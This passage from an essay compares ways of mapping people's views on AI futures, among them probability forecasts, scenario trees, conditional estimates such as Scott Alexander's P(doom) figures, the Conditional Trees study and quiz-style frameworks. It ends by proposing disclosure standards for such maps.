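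People can instead give a probability to each outcome. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) shows that 245 forecasters collectively gave 29.9% to Futurama, 26.3% to AI-Dystopia and 18.3% to Singularia. No world gets a third of the probability, so naming only the most likely one would hide most of what the forecasters believe. They seem more certain that civilization will continue, as it does in both Futurama and AI-Dystopia, than they are about whether people will like the result.

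The *Map of AI futures* puts a slider at every branch and calculates the probability of each ending. One user's sliders produced an 8.9% chance of extinction and a 1.1% chance of a good outcome, with nearly everything else ambiguous. The user actually believed that extinction had a 10% chance and utopia 88%. The tree may have lacked some of the ways things could go well, as the user suspected, or the user may have underestimated how fast probabilities shrink when they multiply. The sliders showed the user this mismatch, which a yes-or-no tree would not have revealed.

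Probabilities don't help with the last branch in *Five Worlds of AI*, which depends on whether the outcome is good, because that is partly a matter of taste. Aaronson and Barak accept that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs belonged, Aaronson answered that it could fit three of the five categories, depending on whether one thinks life as a cyborg would be heaven, hell or neither.

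### A few conditional estimates

The third alternative keeps the question about P(doom) but makes it precise. In *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, Dahlgren thinks people who ask for a P(doom) at a party mostly want to hear someone's general views. The questions in expert surveys are too complicated for that, so Dahlgren looks for something between the party question and the survey questions. An estimate should name the event, the date by which it happens and the condition it assumes. Ideally, people would also describe the rough shape of their uncertainty.

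Dahlgren proposes five questions:

- In what year will AI bring a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution?
- If governments add no further regulations, how likely is it that AI systems gradually disempower humanity before 2050?
- Do the main risks come from bad actors using AI, or from AI systems that seek to eliminate humanity?
- How heavily should governments regulate future AI?
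- Should leading companies have to open-source their models?

Joan might put the second probability at 12%, and at 3% if governments strictly limited AI instead. Neither the line nor the tree showed that she thinks regulation would make such a difference. The first question suits her less well, because she sees a 45% chance that the transition doesn't come this century, which a rough distribution could express but a single year can't.

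Only the second question fully follows Dahlgren's own rule. The third makes people choose between two dangers, and gradual disempowerment doesn't clearly belong to either, since AI could take over people's roles without trying to eliminate anyone. The last two are about what people want, not what they expect. Dahlgren also suggests scoring the answers from −1 to 1 and plotting the first three as a point in three dimensions, but this would remove the dates and conditions that made the answers informative.

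Scott Alexander's estimates on Astral Codex Ten show how much depends on those details. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity, given companies' current safety efforts. He would raise that to 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage. If AI doesn't eliminate people, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way. The combined chance of either catastrophe is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%.

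Alexander also thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in time. He first gave his 20% estimate before he considered a pause realistic. He hasn't since cut it by 40%, to 12%, partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that would have been safer anyway. He also expects a pause mostly to delay the danger, and delay doesn't lower a P(doom) that has no date. A long pause could have greatly lowered an estimate of the risk by 2050. His post runs to thousands of words, though, and few people would write that much to explain their views to a friend.

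Someone who wants only three or four estimates has to find the right ones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of extinction. A question scored well only if the event was reasonably likely and would change those estimates substantially. Questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

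One of the best questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems would disempower people through administration. The answer counts as yes if, for example, AI systems freeze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A definition this specific leaves little to argue about afterwards, but it is hard to remember.

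The project ran for 17 months, and McCaslin and colleagues name the labour it required as a main drawback. The ranking of individual questions is also uncertain because there were only eight raters. The experts found questions about alignment more informative than the superforecasters did, while the superforecasters found questions about concrete harms more informative. A short list that works well for worried experts might therefore reveal less about sceptics.

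### What Joan's results show

| Instrument | Joan's result | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from doom to optimism | +0.04 | Her hopes and fears roughly balance | That she expects a stall more than any other outcome |
| AI Views Snapshots | "Around 50%" for STEM+ AI by 2100, and 11 other answers | Which beliefs she holds separately, and which other views she finds reasonable | Exact probabilities and an overall picture |
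| *Five Worlds of AI* | Futurama | Her likelier answer at each branch | Her 45% for a stall and 15% for extinction |
| Conditional estimates | 12% without new regulation, 3% with strict limits | How much she thinks regulation matters | What she expects if AI doesn't disempower people |

The snapshot would be most useful to Joan and a friend trying to find out why they disagree, because they could go straight to the questions on which their answers differ most. An official who wants to know whether Joan thinks a law would help needs the two conditional estimates. The tree is probably best for someone who has never thought about the subject, since they see concrete futures before having to give any numbers. A version of the tree with sliders would have preserved all of Joan's beliefs listed in the first table, but she would have had to give a probability at every branch.

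### The case for simple maps

A simple map has to be easy to finish, remember and argue about, and detail can make all three harder. *VET* (Morris, 2026) makes an educational case for simplicity. Most adults have no access to formal teaching about AI and learn about it from news and social media, where exaggeration is common. Morris therefore offers a tool for examining what they read, with three dimensions: whether a text is positive or negative about AI, how effective the writer thinks AI is, and how fast the writer expects it to progress and spread.

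Morris nevertheless draws the framework as a square with four regions, named Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. The drawing merges effectiveness with speed because writers who consider AI powerful usually also expect fast change. Morris acknowledges that Normalcy is an exception, since a person can think AI is capable and still expect it to spread slowly. This is a sensible compromise because four names are easy to remember, and readers can turn to the full framework when an article doesn't fit the square.

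The square can also be used to sort arguments, which is safer than sorting people. Morris uses essays by Altman and Amodei as examples of Hype and, when discussing Doom, lists both men among the signers of the 2023 statement on extinction. A chart of people would have to give each man one position, but a chart of arguments can correctly place the essays under Hype and the statement under Doom.

More precise questions can also reduce participation. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked readers to spend less than five minutes rating their agreement with short statements. One reader replied that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. He wanted questions as exact as those on a forecasting site, but accepted that fewer people would then take part. Woodward agreed that clarity and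 accessibility might conflict.

One statement was that animal suffering "will not persist" after AGI if animals still exist. Some readers took this to mean that all suffering would end, and one feared it implied wiping out animal life. Tidmarsh explained that people who expected major action against factory farming and suffering in the wild could agree with it. The vague wording started a discussion, as defenders of simple quizzes would predict. But anyone who voted without reading the comments may have answered a different question from the one the organizers intended.

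### What a map should disclose

Pollsters already have rules about what to publish. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its code in June 2026. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* require pollsters to disclose enough information for others to review and verify a study's claims. The *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) include who sponsored and conducted the research, the exact wording and presentation of the questions, the response options, and any earlier context that might influence the answers.

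Voting advice tools have standards of their own. Stockinger and colleagues (2024) point out that such a tool organizes information according to its developers' interpretation of politics, and cite the Lausanne Declaration, which set minimal standards for these tools after a workshop of political scientists in 2013. Makers of AI maps interpret their subject just as freely, but no comparable standard for them seems to exist. A reasonable minimum would be to publish:

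- every item and answer option in full, including the questions that a particular user of a tree never sees
- the weight of each answer, and the rule that turns a position into an archetype or an ending
- who answered and how they found the quiz, if the map shows other people's results, and whether public figures answered for themselves or somebody inferred their views
- definitions of terms such as "doom" and "AGI", with the date and conditions that each forecast assumes
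- whether each axis or branch records a forecast or a preference.

All of this would fit on a linked page, so it need not lengthen the quiz. The last item should also appear on the map itself, because people share screenshots without the link. A mapmaker could label an axis that runs from "bad" to "good" as "what I expect" or "what I would want", and should split the axis if it mixes the two.
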